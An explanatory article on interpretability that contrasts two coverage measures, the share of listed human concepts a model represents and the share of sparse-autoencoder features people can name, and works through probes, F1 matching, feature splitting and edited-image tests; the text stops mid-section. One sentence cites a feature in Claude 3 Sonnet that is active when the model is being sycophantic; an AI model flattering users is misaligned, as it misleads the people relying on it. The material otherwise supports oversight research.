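# Concept coverage in two directions: which human concepts a model represents, and which of its features people can name

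## What are the two coverage questions?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer does simple arithmetic on the numbers it receives from the layer before. Training adjusts that arithmetic until the outputs are right. This process doesn't assign meanings to the numbers passed between layers, so researchers in a field called interpretability try to work out those meanings afterwards.

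Part of that field compares the inside of a network with the concepts people use. Researchers can make this comparison in two directions. They can list human concepts and check how many the network represents, or they can extract recurring components from the network and check how many of those components people can name. Both methods produce a percentage, and the two are easy to confuse.

### Activations and neurons

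At any one layer, the network's response to a piece of input is a vector, or ordered list of numbers, called the activation. In a language model, the piece of input is usually a token (a word or part of a word), and the activation also depends on the text before it. In many layers, each number in the vector is the output of one small unit called a neuron.

The obvious way to read an activation is to take one neuron at a time and name it after the inputs that make its value large. This works for some neurons, such as those in image models that respond to curves and little else, but it often fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples: a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean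 text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

### More concepts than dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) worked out in detail the best-known explanation of polysemantic neurons, which is superposition. The explanation assumes that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, and that the concept is more strongly present the further an activation extends in that direction. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but if the directions may be slightly off perpendicular, the number that fits grows exponentially with *n*. A layer of a few thousand neurons could then hold far more concepts than it has neurons.

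If the directions for "dog" and "Portugal" overlap a little, an activation that contains "dog" also contains a faint trace of "Portugal". This interference does little harm when concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Sparse concepts rarely occur together, so the traces rarely add up, and a step that sets small values to zero can remove them. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect of sparsity in a tiny network that had to compress five input properties into two dimensions. When the properties were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

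That is a toy model, and it is not established that large models behave the same way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it because they have other possible causes. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with a single neuron that is either on or off and must tell apart four equally common situations, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron switches on for only one situation, the network gets that one right and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss (the penalty for poor predictions) of about 0.8. If it switches on for two situations, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is about 0.7. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two situations,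 even though no superposition is involved.

The assumption about directions has exceptions too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, each of which takes two dimensions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If concepts lie along directions that do not line up with neurons, researchers usually look for those directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. This set is called the dictionary, and each entry is a feature. The version below is the one Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

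Let **x** be an activation with *D* numbers in it, and let *F* be the number of features, which the researcher chooses and which is usually much larger than *D*. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes how active each feature *i* is:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

Here **w**ᵢ is a list of *D* learned weights and *b*ᵢ is a learned offset. The dot product multiplies each number in **x** by its weight and adds up the results. ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so a feature is off unless the activation points far enough in the direction of **w**ᵢ.

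The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from the features that are on:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F\mathbf{d}_F$$

Here *f*ᵢ is short for *f*ᵢ(**x**), the vector **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and **c** is a fixed starting point that all activations share. Training then adjusts every weight, offset and direction to make the following loss small, averaged over a great many activations:

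$$\text{loss} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\,\big(f_1\|\mathbf{d}_1\| + f_2\|\mathbf{d}_2\| + \dots + f_F\|\mathbf{d}_F\|\big)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty for using features, with a weight λ that the researcher sets. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild every activation from a large mixture of features, and its dictionary would be no easier to read than the neurons. The penalty favors features that each capture something recurrent, so that a few of them suffice for any one input. It includes the length of **d**ᵢ because training could otherwise halve every *f*ᵢ and double every **d**ᵢ, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Later designs often drop the penalty and keep only the *k* most active features for each input.

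Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Each dictionary lacks features for whatever the model stores in the unexplained variance.

This process uses no human concepts and produces a numbered list of features. Feature 31,164,353 of the largest dictionary is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, but a person or another model had to look at examples to discover that. The researcher chooses the length of the list, and Shi and colleagues caution against reading it as a count of what the model represents.

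### How a probe differs

A probe begins with the concept. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents "this text is in French". She collects activations from texts that people have labelled as French or not French, and fits a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart, often a logistic regression:

$$p(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)}}$$

The output is an estimated probability that the concept is present. If the estimates hold up on new texts, the activations carry the information.

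Like the encoder, a probe takes a weighted sum of the activation and adds an offset. A probe learns its weights from labelled examples of one concept, while a sparse autoencoder learns them by trying to rebuild unlabelled activations. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that each item needs its own probe, so probing cannot find anything the researcher did not anticipate. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the contrast as one between concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs. Probes can therefore help answer the question of which human concepts a model represents, but not the other coverage question. Asking what share of probes people can name would be pointless, because every probe has a name before it exists.

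A successful probe does not prove that a network learned the concept in training or that it uses the concept. Shi and colleagues note that many properties of the input can be read even from networks with random, untrained weights. A trained network may also carry information that it never uses.

### What counts as a concept, and what as a feature

Philosophers disagree about what concepts are. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) avoids the dispute by focusing on what concepts do. A concept applies to some things and not to others, and someone who has it can use it. For example, a child who has the concept of addition can solve sums she has never seen. On this account, a concept is human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it, so the set of human concepts changes over time and did not include "smartphone" a century ago.

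To count concepts, we can define a concept more simply as a category or property that people can state and can judge present or absent in an input. Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any reusable unit of information, whether or not people have words for it. The narrower definition suits a checklist because people can only check for concepts they can state. It leaves open whether some unnamed features represent concepts that humans lack.

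A feature, which many papers call a "latent", is one entry in a dictionary, with its direction and its activation on each input. Calling something a feature does not imply that people can understand it. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as properties that humans understand, but decided against it because a model that predicts how proteins fold might pick up on chemical structure that chemists have yet to recognise.

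A feature that people can name may not be a concept in the philosopher's sense. Chalmers gives the example of a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model is being sycophantic. A person can flatter others without thinking about flattery, or even without having the concept, so this feature may mark a disposition of the model rather than a concept. Other nameable features may correspond to whole propositions, such as that a piece of code is unsafe.

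Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must become active when the concept is present, and removing or altering the part must change the role the concept plays in the model's predictions. Coverage figures based on matching activity to labels address only the first condition.

### Precision, recall and F1

Deciding whether a feature matches a concept requires a measure of agreement between them. Suppose 20 of 100 short texts mention a dog, and a feature is active on 16 of the 100, including 12 that mention a dog.

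Precision is the share of the feature's activations that are correct: 12 out of 16, or 0.75. Recall is the share of the dog texts that the feature picks up: 12 out of 20, or 0.60. The F1 score combines the two as a harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A feature that is active on all 100 texts has a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.20. The ordinary average of these is 0.60, but the feature's F1 is 0.33.

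Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) use this kind of comparison on image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They treat each feature as on or off for each image and compare it with human annotations of what the image shows. In the simplest version of the method, they match each concept to the feature with the highest F1. A larger dictionary has more features that could match a concept by chance, so they subtract the score that an untrained autoencoder reaches by the same procedure.

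A matching rule then sets a threshold. With the dog feature above, "dog" counts as covered if the threshold is an F1 of 0.6 but not if it is 0.7, even though the model is the same.

### Two fractions with different denominators

The two coverage questions now come down to two fractions:

$$\text{concept coverage} = \frac{\text{concepts on the list with a matching feature or a successful probe}}{\text{all concepts on the list}}$$

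$$\text{nameable share} = \frac{\text{features with a label that passes a stated test}}{\text{all features examined}}$$

The first question is what share of a list of human concepts the model represents, and the second is what share of the model's features people can name. The two shares can be far apart. In an invented example, a researcher has a list of 10 animals and a dictionary of 40 features from an image model. Eight of the animals have one matching feature each, so concept coverage is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Volunteers then try to label all 40 features and succeed with 12: the eight animal features and four more for snow, night, crowds and lettering. No label for the other 28 passes the test, so the nameable share is 12 out of 40, or 30%.

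Either figure can move while the other stays put:

| Case | Concept coverage | Nameable share |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8/10 = 80% | 12/40 = 30% |
| Ten musical instruments replace the animals, and two of them match | 2/10 = 20% | 12/40 = 30% |
| The dictionary gains 40 features that nobody can name | 8/10 = 80% | 12/80 = 15% |
| Better labelling brings the number of named features to 30 | 8/10 = 80% | 30/40 = 75% |

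If we know only that 8 of the 10 animals have a feature each, and we count those eight features as named, the nameable share could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. It could even be below 20%, because one feature may match two concepts that usually appear together, and a feature may clear a lenient bar for "dog" while the label "dog" fails a stricter test. If we know only that 12 of the 40 features have names, concept coverage could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, because those names might include all ten animals or none of them. The denominator of the nameable share also depends on choices such as whether the researcher first removes dead features, which never activate on the sample.

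### Why people want each figure

Concept coverage helps show whether a model shares our categories. If networks that learn only to predict end up with human concepts, this suggests that people may also have formed those concepts by solving prediction problems, without needing an inborn sense of how the world divides up. Freiesleben explains that this is why the question interests philosophers as well as engineers. Even if concept coverage were high, we still wouldn't know what else the model represents.

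The share of features that people can name helps show how much of the model's internal vocabulary, as the dictionary represents it, people can read. This matters most to people who hope to oversee AI systems by looking inside them. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated some of Anthropic's experiments on an open model. They accept that many features may match human concepts while others do not, and ask how to tell which are which and how the readable features interact with the unreadable ones.

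Chalmers imagines a "concept log", made by running the autoencoder alongside a working model and recording which concepts are active at every token. With the invented dictionary, 28 of the 40 features that could appear in the log would have no name, so their entries would be blank. The proportion of blanks in an actual log could be higher or lower, because the nameable share counts every feature equally, whether it is active on every page or on one page in a million.

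## Which human concepts are counted, and when does a feature match one?

Before measuring coverage, researchers choose which concepts to list and how well a feature must agree with a concept to count as a match. The coverage figure depends on both choices.

### Where the lists come from

The largest lists of human concepts come from reference works on vocabulary. WordNet, a database of English, groups words into sets of synonyms called synsets and links each set to more general and more specific ones. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) studies those links with sparse autoencoders and treats each synset as a separate concept. It reports that WordNet is 66% nouns, 23% verbs and 11% adjectives. ConceptNet covers many languages and connects words and short phrases with labelled links such as "is a" or "used for". *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes compiling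 it from expert-made resources, crowdsourcing and games designed to collect knowledge.

Psychologists have built smaller lists with more information about each entry. In *THINGS*, Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019) sampled 1,854 object concepts from the concrete, picturable nouns of American English and collected at least 12 photographs of each. *THINGSplus* adds people's ratings of the objects' properties, such as size. It also explains that researchers who pick concepts by hand, rather than sampling them systematically, risk a narrow and unrepresentative set.

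A list of concepts can also come from people's judgements of similarity. Volunteers see three objects and choose the odd one out, and researchers then fit a statistical model to find the dimensions that best account for their choices. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 such dimensions. Some have simple names, such as "food-related" and "white", but others are "wood-related or brown" and "repetitive or spiky". People evidently use these dimensions, but it is harder to judge whether a photograph shows something "repetitive or spiky" than whether it shows a dog.

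In annotated image collections, people have already labelled which images contain each concept. CUB-200-2011 contains bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, such as bill shape and belly pattern, and COCO contains everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object. A researcher who takes a word from WordNet must still find inputs that contain the concept. Specialists have their own lists, including properties of board-game positions and database annotations of proteins.

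### Four word lists compared

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, compared four lists while studying CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They broke parts of CLIP's weights into directions and described each direction as a combination of a few concepts from a list. They rated the lists as follows, where granularity means the ability to capture fine distinctions:

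| List | Number of concepts | Granularity | Filtering of unsafe content | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextSpan (image descriptions written by ChatGPT) | 3,498 | Low | High | English |
| SpLiCE (frequent words and word pairs from captions) | 15,000 | Medium | High | English |
| WordNet | 153,000 | High | Medium | English |
| ConceptNet 5.5 | 1.35 million | High | Low | Many |

Some of these properties follow from how people cleaned the lists. SpLiCE removed near-duplicates, which also removed distinctions such as that between "cherry red" and "scarlet red". The TextSpan and SpLiCE lists leave out sexual and violent terms, so anyone using them would miss the directions encoding nudity and violence that Gentile and colleagues found in CLIP.

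ConceptNet gave the closest reconstructions of CLIP's directions with all three methods, whether the researchers allowed 5 concepts per direction or 50. Part of that advantage would come from size alone, because a search through 1.35 million candidates will usually find a closer fit than one through 3,498, even if the extra entries are irrelevant. The comparison did not correct for this.

The size of a named list can also vary. *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (2024) puts ConceptNet at over 200,000 concepts, far below 1.35 million. It also recommends removing duplicates, leading articles and any entry of more than three words. Two studies that use ConceptNet may therefore measure coverage against different numbers of concepts. The same paper advises against asking a language model to write the list, because the answers are not reproducible.

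### What a list leaves out

Combining lists can introduce an unintended bias. For a word-game experiment, Huynh (2026), in *Consistency Without Alignment*, needed nouns that each had property ratings, similarity judgements, word-association data, a concreteness rating and a frequency. Only 1,118 nouns from THINGS met every condition. Of the natural kinds, such as animals and plants, 87.1% met them all, compared with 62.1% of the artifacts.

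The gap came mainly from the word-association data. Its compilers started with words from earlier association studies and added words that people often gave as responses, so a word was included largely because it comes readily to mind. The gap was 26.4 points among the quarter of words that are rarest in written text and 25.0 points overall, so rarity does not explain it.

A hypothetical example shows how such a filter might affect concept coverage, which Huynh did not measure. Suppose a full list has 500 natural kinds and 1,000 artifacts, and a dictionary has features for 90% of the natural kinds and 60% of the artifacts. Coverage is 70%. The filter would leave about 436 natural kinds and 621 artifacts, raising coverage to 72%. This change is small, but the calculation assumes that the filter keeps a random sample within each group. The words it keeps also tend to be more common, and common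 words are more likely to have features, so the actual rise could be larger.

Templeton and colleagues measured how a concept's frequency affects whether it has a feature, using chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In each of their three dictionaries, a concept became more likely than not to have a feature at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features. By that rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with roughly a billion live features. A list of everyday words will therefore show higher coverage than a list that includes rare ones.

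A missing feature does not show that the model lacks the concept. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, gives several possible explanations for an unsuccessful search, including the researcher's choice of layer, the dictionary's design and the data used to train the dictionary. Rare concepts are especially likely to be missed because of the training data.

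The effect of leaving out abstract concepts is harder to predict. Templeton and colleagues found features for sarcasm and inner conflict, neither of which could appear in a list of picturable objects such as THINGS. We therefore can't infer a model's coverage of such concepts from its coverage of THINGS.

Many features in Claude 3 Sonnet respond to the same concept in several languages, so if a list has separate entries for "dog", "chien" and "perro", one feature could account for three matches. An English-only list avoids this but omits concepts for which English has no word. A feature might also appear to match a list of Hindi words because it responds to the Devanagari script and not to any of the words' meanings. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend checking for this with the same content written in different scripts.

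### From a number to a yes or no

Once researchers have a list of concepts, they need a rule for deciding when a feature matches one. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, represent a concept by the set of inputs it applies to and a feature by the set of inputs on which it is active. Matching then means comparing the two sets.

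The comparison can give different answers depending on whether it starts from the concept or the feature. Suppose a feature is active on every picture of a tiger and every picture of a car. Someone searching for "tiger" will find that this feature covers all the tigers, while someone naming the feature will have to call it "tigers and cars".

Zhang and colleagues also prove that some concepts cannot have a perfect feature. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can isolate a concept exactly only if such a boundary can separate every example of the concept from everything else. If other inputs surround the examples, no single ReLU feature can isolate them, however well training goes.

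A feature's activation is a number, so the researcher must choose a cutoff above which the feature counts as on. Klotz and colleagues use zero. The choice can decide whether a concept counts as covered. The invented dog feature was active on 16 texts, four of them by mistake, and had an F1 of 0.67. Suppose three of the four mistaken activations are very weak. A slightly higher cutoff would exclude them, leaving the feature on for 13 texts, 12 of which mention a dog, and raising its F1 to 0.73. If the matching rule requires 0.7, "dog" would now count as covered.

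Whether a feature matches a concept also depends on how agreement is measured. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They took correct labels and either removed half of the examples each label covered or doubled the number by adding random ones. A sound measure should give the altered label a lower score. Only five passed: F1, intersection over union (the examples that both the feature and the label cover, as a share of those that either covers), correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve.

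Their example of what goes wrong is a neuron that responds to pets. The test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

If the right label for a feature is "pet", precision is equally high for "animal" and recall is equally high for "dog" and "cat", but F1 is highest for "pet". (Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names precision and recall because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity.) Plain accuracy fails when a concept is rare. If the concept occurs in one text out of 100, a feature that never activates agrees with the labels 99% of the time.

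F1 still has the weakness of needing a cutoff. Correlation uses the full range of activations, and it identified the correct labels better than F1 on neurons whose function was known, scoring 0.88 on average against F1's 0.81. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that reducing a neuron's activations to yes or no loses information and that no single cutoff suits every neuron.

The simplest rule matches each concept separately to the feature with the highest F1, so one feature can be the best match for several concepts.

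### When one concept has several features

The best single feature can match a concept poorly even when the dictionary captures the concept well, because a larger dictionary may split one feature into several more specific ones (feature splitting). Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their dictionary of 1 million features, two in its place in the dictionary of 4 million, and eleven more specific ones in the dictionary of 34 million.

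If each of the eleven features were active on a different eleventh of the mentions of San Francisco and on nothing else, each would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.09, giving an F1 of 0.17. "San Francisco" would fail any reasonable threshold, although together the features would identify every mention without a mistake. If two features split the mentions equally, the best F1 would be 0.67. A larger dictionary can therefore lower concept coverage while representing the concept in finer detail. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) similarly explains a drop in its own measure, which is based on features' weights, by saying that when several features share a concept, each carries a weaker signal and fewer pass a fixed threshold.

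Splitting results partly from the pressure to use few features at a time. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) describes two properties, A and B, that sometimes occur together. A dictionary can store them as two features, which are both active when both properties are present. It can also store three features, "A only", "B only" and "A and B", so that at most one is active at a time. The second arrangement always has fewer active features on average, so the training penalty tends to favour it, even though nobody would list "A only" as a concept.

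Splitting can also happen when the data contains no finer distinctions. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes artificial data drawn from two round clusters. Two features should be enough, but a randomly initialised dictionary with enough features reaches a lower loss than the ideal pair. Shi and colleagues cite a version in which 1,000 random features beat the best two in a space of 100 dimensions. We therefore can't assume that eleven features reflect eleven distinctions the model makes.

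Dictionaries can also distort concepts through feature absorption, in which a general feature stops activating on cases that a more specific feature covers. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a feature for female names that is active on all of them except "Lily", which has its own feature. This slightly lowers the general feature's recall. According to Shi and colleagues, dictionaries that are too small can merge concepts that often occur together into one feature.

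One way to detect splitting is to let a probe use more features and check whether it improves. *A is for Absorption* (2024) did this for the first letters of words, using probes that could read only a fixed number of features. Allowing a second feature raised the F1 score sharply for words that begin with L but made little difference for N. The jump for L suggests that the dictionary had split that concept in two.

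### Matching a concept to a group of features

Klotz and colleagues built this idea into their matching rule. In their example, the bird attribute "striped belly", a dictionary may have one feature for stripes and another for bellies, and neither alone reaches a high F1. Their algorithm, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP), therefore searches for a small group of features that together match a concept.

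The algorithm picks features by a variant of F1 with an adjustable weight β:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2) \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\beta^2 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

With β = 1, this is the ordinary F1 score. The researchers recommend β = 0.5, which gives precision more weight than recall. Low recall in one feature does no harm, because other features in the group can cover what it misses, but they cannot remove its false activations.

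This invented example has ten photographs, and the first six show a boat. The feature names are just for the reader, since the algorithm uses only which photographs each feature is active on.

| Feature | Active on photographs | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sailing boats | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Sails | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Oars | 5, 6, 10 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
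| Water | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

A rule that takes the single best F1 would match "boat" to the water feature. FBMP with β = 0.5 goes as follows:

1. It picks the feature with the highest F0.5, "sailing boats". The group's F1 is 0.80.
2. It crosses off the boat photographs that this feature covers. Photographs 5 and 6 remain.
3. It scores every feature again, now against photographs 5 and 6 alone. "Sails" scores 0, "water" 0.29 and "oars" 0.71, so it picks "oars".
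4. It treats the group as active whenever at least one member is active. The group now covers photographs 1 to 6 and, wrongly, 10. Its F1 against the original boat labels is 0.92, an improvement, so "oars" stays.
5. No boat photographs remain, and a further feature could not raise the F1. The algorithm stops.

Crossing off the covered photographs is the important step. If we simply took the two features with the highest F0.5 at the start, we would get "sailing boats" and "sails", which overlap completely, so the F1 would stay at 0.80. In one experiment, on COCO with a dictionary of 2,048 features, groups of up to ten features scored 0.40 with FBMP and 0.16 with the simple method, after a correction for chance.

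FBMP suits cases like San Francisco, where each feature covers a different part of the concept. It suits the "striped belly" example less well. A group that is active when either the stripe feature or the belly feature is active will respond to every striped back and every plain belly. Isolating striped bellies requires both features to be active at once, which is how Zhang and colleagues combine features in their experiments. (The formula that Klotz and colleagues print for their overall score also requires every feature to be active, but their algorithm requires only one.)

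Groups should also be limited in size. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 features, half of the 312 bird attributes needed five or fewer. They suggest that the dictionary has not properly learned an attribute that needs more than ten, and they set the default limit at three. A group's meaning also may not be the sum of its members' meanings. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) measured the similarity of words by how many active features they shared. These similarities broadly matched human groupings of concepts, but slightly less well than similarities computed directly from the activations.

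### Why some matches happen by chance

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain whose signals appeared to predict the people's emotions. The standard analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the mistake with a language model whose weights are random. Some components of the model's activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, at the usual significance level.

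Searching for the best feature carries the same risk. Suppose an unrelated feature has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the matching rule for "dog". If a dictionary has 128 independent features of this kind, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.999¹²⁸, or about 12%. With 4,096 features, it is 98%. Real features are not independent, so the figures would differ.

Klotz and colleagues confirmed the effect of size with untrained dictionaries. As these grew from 128 to 4,096 features, their best matches steadily improved, although they had learned nothing. This is the untrained score that the researchers subtract. If *A* is the number of concepts on the list, and *F*₁(*a*) is the F1 of the feature or group matched to concept *a*, then:

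$$\text{MATCHScore} = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A} F_1(a)$$

$$\Delta\text{MATCHScore} = \text{MATCHScore}_{\text{trained}} - \text{MATCHScore}_{\text{untrained}}$$

Trained dictionaries scored clearly higher than untrained ones. This result was not guaranteed, because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that partly random dictionaries nearly matched trained ones on several common measures.

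The MATCHScore is an average F1, not a measure of concept coverage. The average is 0.5 if half the concepts have an F1 of 1 and the rest have 0, or if every concept has an F1 of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, coverage is 50% in the first case and zero in the second. For the same reason, subtracting one average from another doesn't show which matches were due to chance. A coverage figure would need a random baseline for each concept.

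The main experiments used CLIP and DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. Klotz and colleagues trained four designs of sparse autoencoder on each model's activations, in six sizes from 128 to 4,096 features, and matched the features to the CUB attributes and the COCO objects. Groups of features generally matched better than single features. Scores were higher for the 80 COCO objects than for the 312 bird attributes, probably because a giraffe and an umbrella are easier to tell apart than a yellow crown and a yellow throat. On the CLIP activations, every dictionary scored well below probes trained on the same labels, so the matched features missed some of the information about the attributes in the activations.

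Larger dictionaries usually matched better, even after the subtraction. With CLIP and the bird photographs, however, two designs matched best at 256 and 512 features and then declined.

### Testing a match by changing the picture

A feature can match a concept's label well but represent something related instead. In the boat example, the water feature had the highest F1 because boats are usually on water. Klotz and colleagues found a real case with the COCO label "sports ball". The four photographs that most activated the matched feature were all related to tennis, but one contained no visible ball. For the attribute "orange upperparts", three of the top four birds lacked the label because the orange was on their undersides, so the feature had picked up the colour but not its location.

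Matching features to concepts on ordinary photographs can't separate a concept from the things that usually appear with it. The researchers therefore made pairs of images that differ in one respect. For the bird set, synCUB, an image-editing model changed one attribute of a bird, for example turning a plain breast into a spotted one, and kept the pose and background the same. For the COCO set, synCOCO, it removed one kind of object from a scene. The researchers did not add objects because the results could look unrealistic, as a car in a dining room would.

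An automatic classifier and human reviewers then checked the results. They kept 2,933 of 3,063 bird pairs, covering 43 attributes, and 2,534 of 9,000 COCO pairs, covering 79 objects. People looked at every remaining COCO pair but only at the bird pairs that the classifier flagged. The researchers estimate that about 10% of the unflagged bird pairs are faulty.

The test asks whether the matched features switch on when the attribute appears and off when it disappears. For each pair, the change is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) combines the average change for added attributes with the average for removed ones:

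$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

If a plain belly becomes striped, the "striped" group should switch on and the "plain" group should switch off, giving a score of 1 − (−1) = 2. The highest possible score for COCO is 1 because its image pairs involve only removals. If we removed the boat from a photograph of a lake, the water feature would stay on and score 0.

Untrained dictionaries scored close to zero, as they should. Among trained dictionaries, a better match did not always mean a better response to the edits. With CLIP and the bird images, matching for TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on each image, improved up to 2,048 features, but its TAPAScore peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. On COCO, matching improved with size for all four designs and levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 features, but for three of the four the TAPAScore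 eventually declined. The extra features in larger dictionaries appear to have improved agreement with the labels by detecting things that accompany a concept. Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate sizes are best.

That conclusion has exceptions. The fourth design, Matryoshka, which learns nested dictionaries of increasing size, kept improving on COCO up to 2,048 features. With DINOv2 the declines were generally milder, and on the bird images Matryoshka did best at the largest sizes. The bird collection may also be too small for the larger dictionaries, since two of the designs reconstructed new activations less accurately as their dictionaries grew, a sign of overfitting. All of these dictionaries are far smaller than the 34-million-feature dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, so we can't infer from these results what a moderate size would be for a large language model.

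Features matched to attributes that the edit was supposed to leave alone also changed in 12% of cases on COCO and 21% on the bird images. The second rate is not negligible, though Klotz and colleagues regard this as low. Some of these changes may come from imperfect edits, and others from features that respond to more than their matched attribute.

Edited pairs still give much better evidence than a list of top examples. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider the evidence for a label weak if it comes only from selected activating examples, and they ask for tests with counterexamples that nearly fit the label. An edited pair provides such a counterexample by design. But it shows how a feature responds to a change in the image, not whether the vision model uses that feature. The bird pairs also test only 43 of the 312 attributes, so the matches for the other 269 are based only on correlation.

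## What share of a concept list has its own feature?

The share depends mainly on how common the listed concepts are and how many features the dictionary has. In the best-known count for a large language model, Templeton and colleagues found matching features for about 60% of London's boroughs in Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model released in March 2024.

### The London boroughs

The researchers wanted to know whether their dictionaries had a feature for every member of a family of concepts, such as every major city. They checked each concept in three steps:

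1. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short phrase naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which features were active on the last token.
2. They took the five most active features and had Claude 3 Sonnet write a description of what each one responds to.
3. A person read the descriptions and judged whether any of them singled out the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing about the feature.

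The matching rule therefore depends on a judgement about a feature's written description, not on a minimum F1 score. A feature described as responding to mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman would not count as a match for Feynman, but it would barely count if the description said "especially" instead.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs when asked and name dozens of streets in many of them, but even the dictionary of 34 million features lacked a recognisable feature for about 13 boroughs. Templeton and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents much more than their dictionaries captured, and they suggest that larger dictionaries might find some of the rest. The model might also represent some boroughs through combinations of more general features.

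The 60% could be too low, because the search covered only five features on one token. A borough's feature might rank sixth, or be active on "Tower" but not on "Hamlets". The 60% could also be too high, because a feature for one neighbourhood of Hackney would count as "part of the concept", and nobody checked how many mentions of Hackney the feature responds to. Some of these matches might fail a rule requiring an F1 of 0.6.

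### The frequency rule

To find out why some concepts lacked features, the researchers compared how likely each concept was to have one with how often people mention it. They started with the chemical elements. They estimated how often people mention each one by searching text similar to the dictionary's training data for its name with a space on either side. This overcounts "lead", which is usually a verb.

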